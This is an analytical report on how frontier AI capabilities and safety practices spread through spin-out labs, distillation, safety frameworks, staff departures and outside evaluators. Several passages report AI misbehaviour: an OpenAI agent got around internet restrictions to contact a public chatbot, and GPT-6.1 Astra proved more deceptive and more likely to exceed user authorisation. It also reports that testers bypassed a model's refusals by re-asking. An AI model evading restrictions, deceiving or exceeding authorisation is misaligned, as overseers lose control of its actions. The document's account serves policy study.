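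Anthropic is in a good position to know who used its models, but outsiders can't check its records. It also supports export controls on chips and argues that distillation strengthens the case for them. Most importantly, the number of exchanges doesn't show how much a model improved. If each of DeepSeek's exchanges produced 2,000 tokens, they would total 300 million, or 0.002% of the 14.8 trillion tokens in V3's training data. That can't account for most of what DeepSeek's models can do, although a small set of well-chosen answers can teach a model much more than its size suggests. At the same length, MiniMax's 13 million exchanges would total 26 billion tokens, so distillation may have mattered much more there.

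Distillation and open weights also tend to spread capabilities without the original lab's safeguards. Anthropic warns that distilled models probably won't keep those safeguards. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers got past the refusals by asking again.

Stealing a closed model's weights would be the fastest route, because the thief would have the model itself without months of delay. A departing employee could steal them, but Pilz and colleagues are more concerned about competitors, governments and large terrorist groups that break in from outside.

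### DeepSeek

DeepSeek, founded in 2023, is the best test of whether a lab needs people from the existing frontier labs. Its R1 model came close to the frontier in January 2025. DeepSeek reported that R1 performed about as well on reasoning tasks as the December 2024 version of OpenAI's o1.

To find out who built DeepSeek's models, Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, searched OpenAlex, a public database of research, for the 223 people credited on the company's first five papers. They found institutional histories for 201, of whom 111 had only ever been at Chinese institutions. Another 49 had been at an American institution, 31 of them for just one year.

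The Hoover Institution's June 2026 update added two papers, bringing the total to 356 authors. The share who had spent their whole recorded careers in China barely changed, at 145 of the 271 with known histories (53.5%). Only ten of the 31 people who contributed to every paper were in this group. The 80 authors with American experience were the most cited.

Zegart and Johnston conclude that American institutions train people who then strengthen China's AI industry. They may be right, but those institutions are mostly universities. The study's 2025 list of American employers and schools includes Google once and omits OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The study therefore offers almost no evidence that DeepSeek depended on former staff of American frontier labs.

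OpenAlex builds its work histories from publications, so it can miss jobs at companies that publish little, which today include most frontier labs. It also seems to confuse people who share a name. The American list includes a children's hospital, the licensing organisation Creative Commons and ORCID, a register of researchers' identities, where language-model engineers are unlikely to have worked. Such mix-ups would usually add foreign jobs to someone's record, so the true share of authors who never left China may be higher than 53.5%.

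DeepSeek's staff seem to have learned a lot by building increasingly large models. They described models with 67 billion parameters in January 2024, 236 billion in May and 671 billion in December, and reported that they never had to roll back the training of the largest. Keeping a big run stable takes the kind of tacit knowledge that a new lab might gain by hiring from a rival, but DeepSeek's team apparently developed it themselves.

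It also used much less compute than some of its rivals. In Epoch AI's data, the May 2025 version of R1 used an estimated eighth of the training compute of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was three months older, and scored about the same. The general decline in the compute needed to reach a given score would have saved only about a quarter in that time. DeepSeek may have had better methods, or learned from other labs' models, or both. Others could not necessarily have done the same cheaply. DeepSeek's well-known figure of $6 million for V3 covers only the final training run, and Zegart and Johnston cite experts who put the true cost of compute closer to half a billion dollars.

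So a lab with enough money and good graduates can get within months of the frontier without being a spin-out of a frontier lab. If the American spin-outs had never existed, DeepSeek could probably still have built R1, though perhaps somewhat later, because it wouldn't have had their published work to read. Hiring people from a frontier lab might have helped DeepSeek get there sooner. DeepSeek is also only one lab, with an unusually strong supply of local talent.

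### Spin-outs that could matter more

A spin-out that can't afford to build the most capable models may still spread capabilities widely if it gives or sells other people the means to build and adapt models. Mistral and Reflection do this, or plan to, by releasing open weights. Once the weights are released, the company can't recall them, monitor what people do with their copies, or ban anyone from using them. Users can also often remove a model's training to refuse harmful requests.

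How much a new release adds depends on what people can already download. GLM-5.2 was the most capable open model at hacking when AISI tested it, and Kimi K3 has since overtaken it. A model from Mistral or Reflection that is worse at hacking than both gives attackers little they don't already have, unless it is much easier to run. A lower price is unlikely to matter much, since AISI estimates that one long attack on its simulated network already costs just $1.19 with V4-Pro, compared with about $85 with Opus 4.5. Reflection is well funded and has a better chance than most of releasing a more capable open model than any now available. If it does, that release will matter more than the founding of dozens of less prominent startups.

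Open models also help defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. The article also gives the opposing argument that attackers adapt faster, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't.

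Thinking Machines sells Tinker, a service for fine-tuning open-weight models, which means training an existing model further on the customer's own data. Customers don't have to manage the chips, so they need less skill and money. Someone could use fine-tuning to make a model better at a harmful task or to remove its refusals. But the base models are already public, and a determined user could do the same work on rented chips. Thinking Machines can also inspect the training data and close suspicious accounts, which it couldn't do if customers downloaded a model and trained it elsewhere. Whether Tinker adds to the danger therefore depends mostly on how closely the company watches its customers. No documented case links Tinker to a dangerous capability.

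Companies that want to automate AI research could have the largest effect. Mirendil plans to sell that capability, and Recursive Superintelligence, another new company, has a similar goal. If a small lab could rent an AI system with an experienced researcher's skill, anyone could get much of the advantage that a spin-out gets from its founders.

Autonomous AI research is itself a dangerous capability, so a company that succeeded in building it would be selling a dangerous capability directly. There is no documented case of either company getting that far. The large labs could also run more copies of such a system than anyone else, so they might extend their lead even while everyone else improves. In the example above, an automated researcher could save the unconnected startup the 13 months that the founders saved the spin-out. The startup would still have to wait the other 22 months, unless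 the automated researcher also found a much cheaper way to train the model.

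## Whether new labs take up safety practice

A lab with a dangerous model can reduce the risk by testing it carefully and limiting who can use it. Founders from a frontier lab may have learned to do both there. Nobody seems to have measured whether AI founders bring these practices to their new firms, but two studies of other industries show that founders can bring more than technology.

Chatterji (2009), in *Spawned with a Silver Spoon?*, found that medical-device startups whose founders had worked for established device makers did better than other startups in the industry. He used patents to look for technology that these startups had inherited, and found little sign that it explained their success. He concluded that the founders' knowledge of regulation and marketing was the more likely reason, though he inferred this and didn't measure it directly.

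In *Organizational Genealogies and the Persistence of Gender Inequality*, Phillips (2005) traced the founders of Silicon Valley law firms back to the firms they had left and looked at which positions women had held there. New firms were more likely to have women in senior positions if the founders' old firms had, and less likely if women there had mostly worked in junior roles.

A company can't sell a new heart valve without a regulator's approval, so knowing how to get approval is worth money. Knowing how to test a model for dangerous capabilities has given AI founders no similar advantage, because they have mostly been free to release models without anyone's approval. Phillips's result is more relevant, since a law firm could make money whether or not it promoted women. It suggests that founders can bring a routine to a new firm even when it isn't profitable. But lawyers who cared about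 promoting women may have chosen employers who did so, in which case the founders' own values would explain the pattern. The same could be true of AI researchers, who also choose their employers.

### How safety frameworks spread

Safety frameworks are the easiest practice to trace because companies publish them. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind in May 2024 with its Frontier Safety Framework.

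Anthropic therefore didn't inherit this practice from OpenAI. Its founders had left OpenAI more than two years earlier, and OpenAI adopted the practice after Anthropic did. But former OpenAI staff were involved from the start, because METR's founder, Beth Barnes, had also worked there.

Later in May 2024, 16 companies promised at the AI Seoul Summit to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined afterwards. By December 2025, 12 of the 20 had published one. Three of the twelve, Anthropic, Cohere and xAI, are spin-outs whose founding teams came largely from frontier labs. Magic, which builds coding models, is also a young company. The others are OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia, the South Korean internet company Naver, and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi.

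According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, six companies, including Mistral and Inflection, had promised to publish a safety framework but had not done so. SSI, Thinking Machines and Reflection never made that promise, and none of them is among the twelve companies that have published one.

The number of companies publishing frameworks doesn't seem to have grown since, as *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) still counted twelve in September 2026. Mistral may have an unpublished framework, because it signed an EU code of practice under which companies send theirs to regulators.

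A deadline probably did more to spread safety frameworks than hiring did. The companies at the Seoul summit had promised to publish theirs before the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. Amazon published its framework on 9 February, and xAI released a draft the next day. The number of companies with frameworks more than doubled that year (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025, *International AI Safety Report*). Most of the twelve companies with frameworks are large and didn't come out of a frontier lab, while SSI and Thinking Machines, which have many former OpenAI staff, have published none.

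### What the frameworks promise

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' safety frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. xAI scored 16% and Magic 11%, both below the median of 18%.

The three spin-outs average 19%, and the eight companies other than Magic average 20%. With so few companies, this shows only that spin-outs don't obviously promise more or less than others. The spin-outs' scores differ far more from one another than the two averages do. The researchers worked at SaferAI, a nonprofit that had helped write G42's framework, which came third with 24%.

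Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best existing promise on every criterion. Let s<sub>ic</sub> be company i's score on criterion c, and w<sub>c</sub> the weight of that criterion, with the weights adding up to 1. Then

score of company i = Σ<sub>c</sub> w<sub>c</sub> s<sub>ic</sub>,

ceiling = Σ<sub>c</sub> w<sub>c</sub> max<sub>i</sub> s<sub>ic</sub>.

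Suppose there are only two criteria, audits and thresholds, with equal weights. A company that scores 90% on audits and 10% on thresholds gets 50% overall, and a company that scores 10% on audits and 50% on thresholds gets 30%. The ceiling is the average of the best score on each criterion, 90% and 50%, which is 70%. For the real frameworks, the ceiling is 54%, three times the median.

For risk governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them, the ceiling is 75% and the median 20%. Anthropic has an executive responsible for its framework, while eight of the twelve companies scored zero for having a risk officer. For risk analysis, which includes deciding how much risk is acceptable, the ceiling is only 39%. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining acceptable risk, because they mostly use words like "severe" without saying what would count. Stelling and colleagues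 suggest that good governance practices exist but most companies haven't adopted them, whereas good methods for risk analysis may not exist yet.

People who leave a lab can help new companies adopt the safety practices it used, but they can't bring a method the lab never had. For example, a founder who has watched a risk officer delay a launch can appoint one at her own company. The limited risk analysis at even the best labs could also have a less technical cause. A company could publish the chance of a disaster that it is willing to accept, but may not want that number in a headline.

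Companies outside the five leading developers made the best promises on 16 of the 65 criteria. G42 has a committee that oversees AI risk, and Nvidia promises regular safety drills. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the leading developers could learn from these companies. But they also suggest that companies with weaker models can promise more because they face less pressure to act on their promises.

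### What happens to the promises later

Companies can revise their frameworks whenever they like. Zhu traced 710 commitments through 12 revisions by seven companies, and checked whether the companies' own changelogs and announcements told readers what had changed. Eight of the revisions came with such an account. They contained 392 material changes, which Zhu defines as changes to things like a commitment's scope, its trigger or how firmly it binds the company. The accounts missed 118 of these completely and described another 134 too vaguely for a reader to know what had happened. The share of undisclosed changes is therefore

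118 / 392 = 30%

on a lenient reading, and

(118 + 134) / 392 = 64%

on a strict one.

Excluding new commitments, 75% of the material changes in the 12 revisions loosened the frameworks by weakening a commitment, removing it or moving it to another document. On the strict reading, companies failed to disclose 70% of these changes, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment. For example, Google DeepMind had set a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, such as by doubling the 2020–2024 pace. It replaced this with "substantially accelerating from historical rates" and announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions.

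xAI published no account of any of its four revisions. They weakened, removed or moved 43 commitments and strengthened 23. Anthropic's balance was worse, at 103 to 14 in the two revisions in Zhu's main sample. It had promised more in the first place, and for five other revisions it published marked-up copies that show every change. But it did not do this for its largest revision, in February 2026, which also loosened its pledge to pause development. On the strict reading, Anthropic left 58 of the 86 changes in that revision undisclosed.

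Zhu coded the changes with help from Anthropic's Claude models, and no other person coded them independently. The count also gives the loss of a major promise the same weight as a minor narrowing. The count is better evidence that frameworks have loosened overall than that any particular company loosened its framework the most.

### Six spin-outs compared

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI, grades companies on their conduct as well as their documents. In December 2025 it gave Anthropic a C+ and xAI a D. Its *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments* (2025) described a growing divide between the top three companies (Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind) and the rest. In the July 2026 edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic again got the highest grade, a C+, but xAI fell to an F. Mistral, graded for the first time,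 came last of nine companies with an F.

Mistral said the index doesn't suit its way of developing AI, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Some of the 37 indicators are probably harder to meet for a company that releases open-weight models, but such a company can still publish a safety framework. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai also release open models, and all three scored higher than Mistral.

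The index has other weaknesses. It scores companies on whether they answered the institute's survey, which Mistral and xAI did not, and whether they endorsed a statement on superintelligence that the institute itself organised. The July edition also added indicators for safety incidents and military use, which may have contributed to xAI's lower grade. These problems might change a grade slightly, but they are unlikely to explain the gap between Anthropic's 2.66 points out of 4.3 and Mistral's 0.33.

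The table compares six spin-outs. Where it says "none public", the company may have something that it hasn't published.

| Company | Framework | Reports on its models | Outside testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Since September 2023 | Publishes results of dangerous-capability tests | AISI has tested its models |
| xAI | Draft in February 2025, final version that August | Released Grok 4 without one | Dropped a firm commitment to it in August 2025 |
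| Cohere | Since 2025 | Promises documentation | Promises security tests by outside firms |
| Mistral | None public | Part of an F for risk assessment from the Future of Life Institute | Part of the same F |
| Safe Superintelligence | None public | Has released no model | None public |
| Thinking Machines | None public | Mainly helps customers tune other companies' models | None public |

Anthropic, SSI and Thinking Machines all have founders who left OpenAI, but their records on safety practice are very different. In this small group, the founders' reasons for leaving may matter more than where they worked. Anthropic's founders were outspoken about safety when they left. But SSI's founders made safety the company's whole purpose and still haven't published a safety framework, so motive can't be the only explanation.

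xAI shows how far conduct can differ from a published policy. It had promised to share its test results, but when it released Grok 4 in July 2025, it did so without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. It published one the following month. The draft of its framework had also set thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Stelling and colleagues note that Grok 4 exceeded the draft's thresholds for hacking, and that the final version, which came out the month after Grok 4, no longer contained them.

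The same revision weakened xAI's promise to let outsiders test its safeguards, mostly by changing "would" to "may". In June 2026 xAI also dropped its promise to deploy a model only if it was dishonest in fewer than half the cases on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. Zhu found that the new version replaced this limit with a general statement about acceptable risk. The Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, and no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a release decision.

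xAI's framework scored 22% for identifying risks, the same as Google DeepMind's. It scored 5% for its plans to address those risks, the lowest of the twelve frameworks. A company can get threat descriptions from published research, but it has to pay for safeguards.

Cohere's framework covers different risks from most of the others. It deals with malware, child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination and insecure code, all of which could cause trouble for the businesses that buy Cohere's models. It leaves out nuclear weapons and models that act or copy themselves without human control, because Cohere considers the research on these risks immature. That view is defensible, but it means the framework covers the harms Cohere's customers would notice and omits some that would mostly affect other people.

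### No policy, or no model that needs one

A missing safety framework is more serious at some companies than at others. Mistral has released models for years and promised a framework in 2024. Its models are less capable than the leading ones, so they may have no abilities that would require special safeguards under another company's framework. But outsiders can't easily tell without published test results.

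SSI has released nothing for outsiders to misuse, and Thinking Machines mostly works with models that are already public. Both are also young. Anthropic published its framework 31 months after it started, and at that pace SSI would publish one in January 2027 and Thinking Machines in September 2027. This comparison is generous to them, because Anthropic had no earlier framework to copy in 2021.

However, a model can cause harm before it is released. In September 2026, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after an agent got around the company's internet restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. SSI plans to go straight to superintelligence, so its most dangerous model might exist inside the company for a long time before anyone outside sees it. SSI therefore needs rules for training and internal use more than most startups do, even though it has no product.

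Magic, a startup, wrote a safety framework before it had a frontier model. It promised to develop detailed tests for dangerous capabilities before deploying models at the frontier of coding. A score of 50% on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, triggers the policy. Such a policy puts almost no burden on a company until its models reach the trigger. SSI and Thinking Machines could write one too, so the burden doesn't explain why they haven't. They may have unpublished internal rules, or they may have had other priorities.

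### Practices that pay for themselves

Cost could explain which practices spread most easily. Suppose a practice costs a company c and makes its product better by an amount worth b. It also prevents expected harm of h, of which the company itself would have paid for a share s. A company that cares only about profit will adopt it if

b + s × h > c.

For example, suppose one more month of testing would cost a company $50 million by delaying a launch, and would cut the chance of a $10 billion disaster by one percentage point. The test would prevent $100 million in expected harm, so it is worth doing. But if the company would pay for only a tenth of the damage, the test would save it only $10 million in expected payments. The company will skip the test unless its founders care about more than profit or someone forces it to test.

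The equation predicts that practices will spread if they improve the product, and that restraint mostly won't if it puts a lab at a disadvantage. Training on human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns from the ratings, fits the first prediction well. Safety researchers helped develop it to make models do what people want, and it also made the models much more useful. OpenAI reported in 2022 that people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Bengio and colleagues describe the method as common and well established, and note that open-source projects publish data, code and training recipes for it. A new lab can therefore use it without hiring anyone from OpenAI.

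Removing dangerous knowledge from a model's training data is harder for new labs to adopt. Bengio and colleagues warn that limiting what a model can do may conflict with commercial aims. For example, customers pay for a model that writes good code, and much of that skill is also useful for hacking.

Teaching a model to refuse harmful requests falls in between. Business customers don't want a chatbot that helps a user make a weapon or one that refuses to discuss kitchen knives. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that measures both kinds of failure and tests whether refusals hold up against common tricks. The index is meant to help users choose a model, so it could give developers a commercial reason to improve. But it can't show whether a company would delay a model that wasn't ready.

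METR's comparison of the twelve frameworks allows a rough test of the hypothesis. The table shows how many of them contain each element, and whether the three spin-outs' frameworks contained it in December 2025.

| Element | Frameworks, out of 12 | Anthropic | xAI | Cohere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Some form of accountability | 12 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
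| Plans for updating the framework | 12 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Security for model weights | 11 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | 9 | Yes | Yes | No |
| How often to run tests | 9 | Yes | No | No |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Yes | No | No |
| Tests that draw out a model's full ability | 7 | Yes | No | No |

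AI companies seem more willing to promise safety practices that also serve their commercial interests. Nearly every framework promises to protect the model weights, which are also the company's most valuable property. Fewer include conditions for halting development, which could put a company behind its competitors. Accountability looks like an exception, since frameworks promise it even though it costs money and doesn't improve the product, but a company can make a vague promise at little expense. In Stelling and colleagues' study, seven of the twelve companies scored zero for internal audits.

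Eight of twelve is still a lot for a promise that could be so expensive to keep. Companies seem less willing to promise restraint as the situation that would require it gets closer. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. Meta also said in its earlier framework that it would not release a model with "high" risk, but its new one allows release if safeguards reduce the risk enough.

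Some labs have shown restraint, though. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Mythos model only to a few trusted organisations because of the model's hacking ability. In September OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests showed it was more deceptive than its predecessor and more likely to exceed what users had authorised. The blog thezvi reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, presented this as a normal decision because the model wouldn't have been good for users. If so, it was partly a product decision and doesn't count strongly against the hypothesis. Anthropic's decision is better counter-evidence, because it held back a model that many customers would have paid for. Smaller spin-outs may never have had a model that called for a similar choice, so nobody knows what they would do.

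### Templates, forums and standards bodies

A new lab can learn much about safety practice without hiring from an older lab. METR's *Published company policies* includes two example safety frameworks, one of them for companies whose models aren't yet at the frontier, and METR offers to talk to labs that want to write their own. SaferAI gave G42 similar help. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, has published a list of what a framework should contain.

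The forum also lets its members share information they wouldn't publish. Amazon mentions in its framework that it uses the forum to exchange signs of attacks and ways to stop them. Anthropic is the only one of the six spin-outs in the forum, so the others don't get this information from it. They may need it more than the members, since a company with 50 employees is unlikely to have a team that tracks attackers.

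Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body by early 2027, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, according to thezvi. It could turn practices that the three labs now follow differently into requirements that a new company can read and an auditor can check. That would help most with governance, where good practice already exists. A standard can't supply risk analysis methods that nobody has developed, although the body could fund research on them.

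The effect of safety standards depends largely on who writes them and who has to follow them. Three large labs might choose tests that they already run and that a startup can't afford, which would protect the large labs from competition as well as make AI safer. If membership is voluntary, a company like xAI could ignore the standards. Governments and large customers could give even a profit-seeking company a reason to comply by refusing to buy from companies that don't meet the standards.

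So far, these routes explain the spread of written rules better than staff movement does. Naver and Amazon could write frameworks without founders from a frontier lab because they had a promise to keep and published examples to follow. The routines behind the documents are harder to copy. A new lab can learn from a template that it should test for the most its model can do, but its testers also need to know whether a poor result means that the model lacks an ability or that they prompted it badly. Only seven of the frameworks cover this kind of testing, and of those only Anthropic's comes from a spin-out. Five of the twelve companies scored zero for explaining how their tests would match what a real attacker could get out of the model. An experienced tester from another lab could probably help such a company more than another template.

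## What happens when safety staff leave

When safety researchers change jobs, safety practice may move from one lab to another without increasing overall. An engineer who changes labs takes technical know-how with her, but her old colleagues usually share it, so both labs can use it. Knowledge about safety can spread in the same way, but using it takes someone with the time to run the tests and the standing to delay a launch. A safety tester who joins a new lab usually stops doing that work for her old one.

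### One researcher and two labs

Suppose lab A has ten safety researchers, who together catch 80% of the serious flaws in its models before release. With nine, they would catch 78%. Lab B has no safety researchers and catches 10%, but with one it would catch 25%. If a researcher moves from A to B, B gains 15 percentage points and A loses only two. But A's models are more capable, so suppose that a flaw A misses does ten times as much harm. If both labs' models have equally many flaws, the overall benefit of the move is

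g h<sub>B</sub> − (1 − r) l h<sub>A</sub>,

where g is B's gain, l is A's loss, r is the share of that loss that a replacement makes up, and h<sub>A</sub> and h<sub>B</sub> are the harm from a missed flaw at each lab.

| What happens | Benefit at B | Cost at A | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A replaces her fully | 15 × 1 | 0 | +15 |
| A hires a newcomer who makes up half the loss | 15 × 1 | 1 × 10 | +5 |
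| A leaves her post empty | 15 × 1 | 2 × 10 | −5 |
| A leaves her post empty, and B gives her no time to test | 0 | 2 × 10 | −20 |
| A leaves her post empty, and B is a lab like A with nine safety researchers | 2 × 10 | 2 × 10 | 0 |

The numbers are invented, but they show why it isn't enough to ask whether the new lab needed her more. In the third row, B gains far more than A loses, but the move still does harm overall because A's models are more dangerous. A replacement who restored a quarter of what A lost would cancel that harm.

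A's real loss could be larger than in the example, because people who resign over safety are often the ones who objected most, and their colleagues may find it harder to object once they have gone. The loss could be smaller if A was already ignoring its safety researchers.

### Departures from OpenAI in 2024 and 2025

OpenAI's Superalignment team worked on how to control AI systems smarter than people. Its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI closed the team the same week. Leike said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team was struggling to get compute, although OpenAI had promised it 20% of the company's total. OpenAI said it was integrating the group more deeply into its other research.

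Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* counted eight recent departures among people known for their concern about safety. OpenAI had reportedly fired two of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. Of the ten people who had contributed to the company's December 2023 announcement of safety research grants, not counting administrative and communications staff, only three still worked there at the time.

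By August, one of those three had also left. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had resigned in April, told Fortune that about 16 of the roughly 30 people working on the safety of future, very capable AI remained. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher believes company is "fairly close" to AGI* reports that he described them as "individually giving up" and said that researchers who wanted to publish on these risks felt a chilling effect. His figure is a rough estimate by a critic of the company, and it's unclear whether it allows for new hires.

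Leike went to Anthropic, and John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who led its alignment work, followed him in August. Anthropic already had a strong safety team, so these moves are closest to the last row of the table, where one leading lab gains what another loses. Leike's move may have done some good if Anthropic gave him the compute he couldn't get at OpenAI.

Others went to new companies. Sutskever founded SSI. Lilian Weng, OpenAI's head of safety, left in November 2024 and joined Thinking Machines, and Schulman moved there from Anthropic in February 2025. SSI and Thinking Machines needed safety expertise more than Anthropic did, but neither has published a safety framework, so outsiders can't tell how much they used these people's expertise.

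Safety teams can also lose staff to other jobs within the same lab. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* describes two such moves from OpenAI's Preparedness team, which tests for catastrophic risks. In July 2024 OpenAI moved the team's head, Aleksander Mądry, to research on AI reasoning. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, stepped down in 2025 to become an intern on a healthcare team. No other lab gained a safety researcher from either move. OpenAI divided the team's work among several teams and put it under a committee whose leaders change every year, which a spokesperson said would combine continuity with fresh perspectives.

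### Resignations and dismissals in 2026

In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma resigned as Anthropic's head of safeguards research. Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up* reports that he found it difficult to ensure the organisation's principles guided what it did. He left to write and study poetry, so his expertise did not move to another lab.

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in early September attracted far more attention, although he hadn't worked on safety. He had spent three years researching model training, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He also left the industry, according to Financial Express' *‘I resigned from Anthropic’* (2026), so the labs lost a little capability know-how and hardly any safety practice. Coxon wrote that many people at OpenAI hadn't understood what was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff had, but were "locked in a race to get there first".

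*Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that two Anthropic safety team leads, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly supported some of what Coxon said but stayed at the company. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, though he considers the risk from present models low. Neither company immediately answered questions from the Associated Press. The AP's report, *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), notes that Anthropic had recently promised to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension".

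A resignation can also affect labs through publicity. Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, and within days the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. His influence on those promises is hard to judge, because more than 1,300 lab employees had called in July for ways to slow AI development, and in August METR had published its investigation of the attack on Hugging Face. Coxon said METR's report had shaken him.

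On 1 October OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni and Korbak had led an influential 2025 paper on monitoring a model's chain of thought, the notes it writes while working through a problem. They wrote it before joining OpenAI, when Balesni was at the evaluator Apollo Research and Korbak was at the UK's AI Security Institute. Their co-authors included Wang and leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, so the idea reached several labs without anyone changing jobs.

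The dispute was partly about contact with outsiders. According to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, OpenAI suspected the three of leaking details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research. Balesni had shared with Greenblatt a proposal for companies to agree not to build models that hide their reasoning. Balesni says that OpenAI had authorised him to discuss it and that he had removed the company's secrets. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR's investigation, which Greenblatt worked on under contract. Greenblatt denies leaking anything to reporters.

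The accounts of the dismissals differ. Korbak says OpenAI told him, without giving details, that it was firing him because of how he communicated with METR. Wang says she was told it was because she had repeatedly opened an executive's email. She says she had asked OpenAI almost a year earlier to remove her access, and that she opened a sensitive message by mistake. An OpenAI spokeswoman later said the access itself wasn't the problem. In a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI said that the three had violated clear policies on sensitive information, that the breach went beyond what they had described, and that it had never fired anyone for raising concerns. OpenAI hasn't published its evidence, so outsiders can't judge who is right.

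Whoever is right, OpenAI may have lost more than three people's work. Korbak, who isn't a neutral witness, says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outside groups or raise concerns. If he is right, safety knowledge will pass less easily between OpenAI and everyone else. Many OpenAI employees still worry about safety, and nearly 400 of them signed the July petition, according to the researchers' letter in The Straits Times' *Fired researchers accuse OpenAI of ‘chilling’ safety efforts*. But signing a petition doesn't require skill in testing models, and probably few of the 400 had worked as closely with other organisations as these three.

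### Organisations that build no frontier models

A safety researcher who leaves a lab can also join an organisation that doesn't compete with it. The best-known example is METR, whose founder, Beth Barnes, had worked at OpenAI. Such organisations can help several labs at once. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start operating outside their developers' control. The year before, METR had decided to assess whole companies as well as single models and to combine the results into reports on the industry, according to its *November 2025 progress report* (2025).

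An assessor who has seen how four companies monitor their agents can recognise when one of them isn't doing something the others do, even if she can't tell that company where the idea came from. People inside a single lab can rarely make that comparison. Labs that evaluators have never visited can also use their published methods and, in METR's case, published templates for safety frameworks.

Suppose the researcher in the example leaves lab A for an evaluator that works with four labs, including A, all with equally dangerous models. If her work helps each lab catch one percentage point more flaws, the benefit is 4 × 1 × 10, or 40. Even if A leaves her post empty, its loss is only 20. If restrictions on what she can see halve her usefulness, the benefit falls to 20 and there is no overall gain. So whether safety improves when staff leave for an evaluator depends heavily on how much access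 the labs give the evaluator.

### Berkeley and London

Many of these organisations are in Berkeley or London. METR and Redwood Research are in Berkeley, close to the San Francisco labs. Apollo Research and the AI Security Institute started in London, where DeepMind is based. Shared offices, such as Constellation in Berkeley and the London Initiative for Safe AI, let small groups work side by side without renting their own offices.

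Both cities probably reduce entry costs more for an evaluator than for a new frontier lab, which spends most of its money on compute that costs about the same anywhere. An evaluator doesn't train frontier models, and the lab it is assessing may provide the compute for its tests, as OpenAI has agreed to do for Apollo. If an evaluator spends 85% of its budget on staff and premises and finishes its work 20% sooner, it saves 17% of the budget. The same speed-up saved about 5% for Humans&, the larger startup in the earlier example. Higher pay and rents could cancel the saving in both cases.

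Training programmes may matter more than offices, because they can increase the number of safety researchers. MATS, which runs in Berkeley and London, pairs newcomers with mentors, some of them at frontier labs. Its alumni have founded several organisations, including Apollo, but counting these would overstate the programme's effect, since some founders would have started an organisation anyway. In the two-lab example, programmes like this make it easier for A to replace the researcher it lost, which can turn a harmful move into a useful one. But a newcomer can't immediately replace someone who has spent years learning why a test gives misleading results.

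Evaluators most need access to models and to the people who build them, and a safety cluster can't provide this access because labs decide who gets it. Knowing people at a lab may help a new group win the lab's trust, but a group with good researchers and a cheap office may still be able to test only the models available to the public.

### Access on the labs' terms

Labs' outside evaluators often work under tight restrictions. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve what METR published (METR, 2026).

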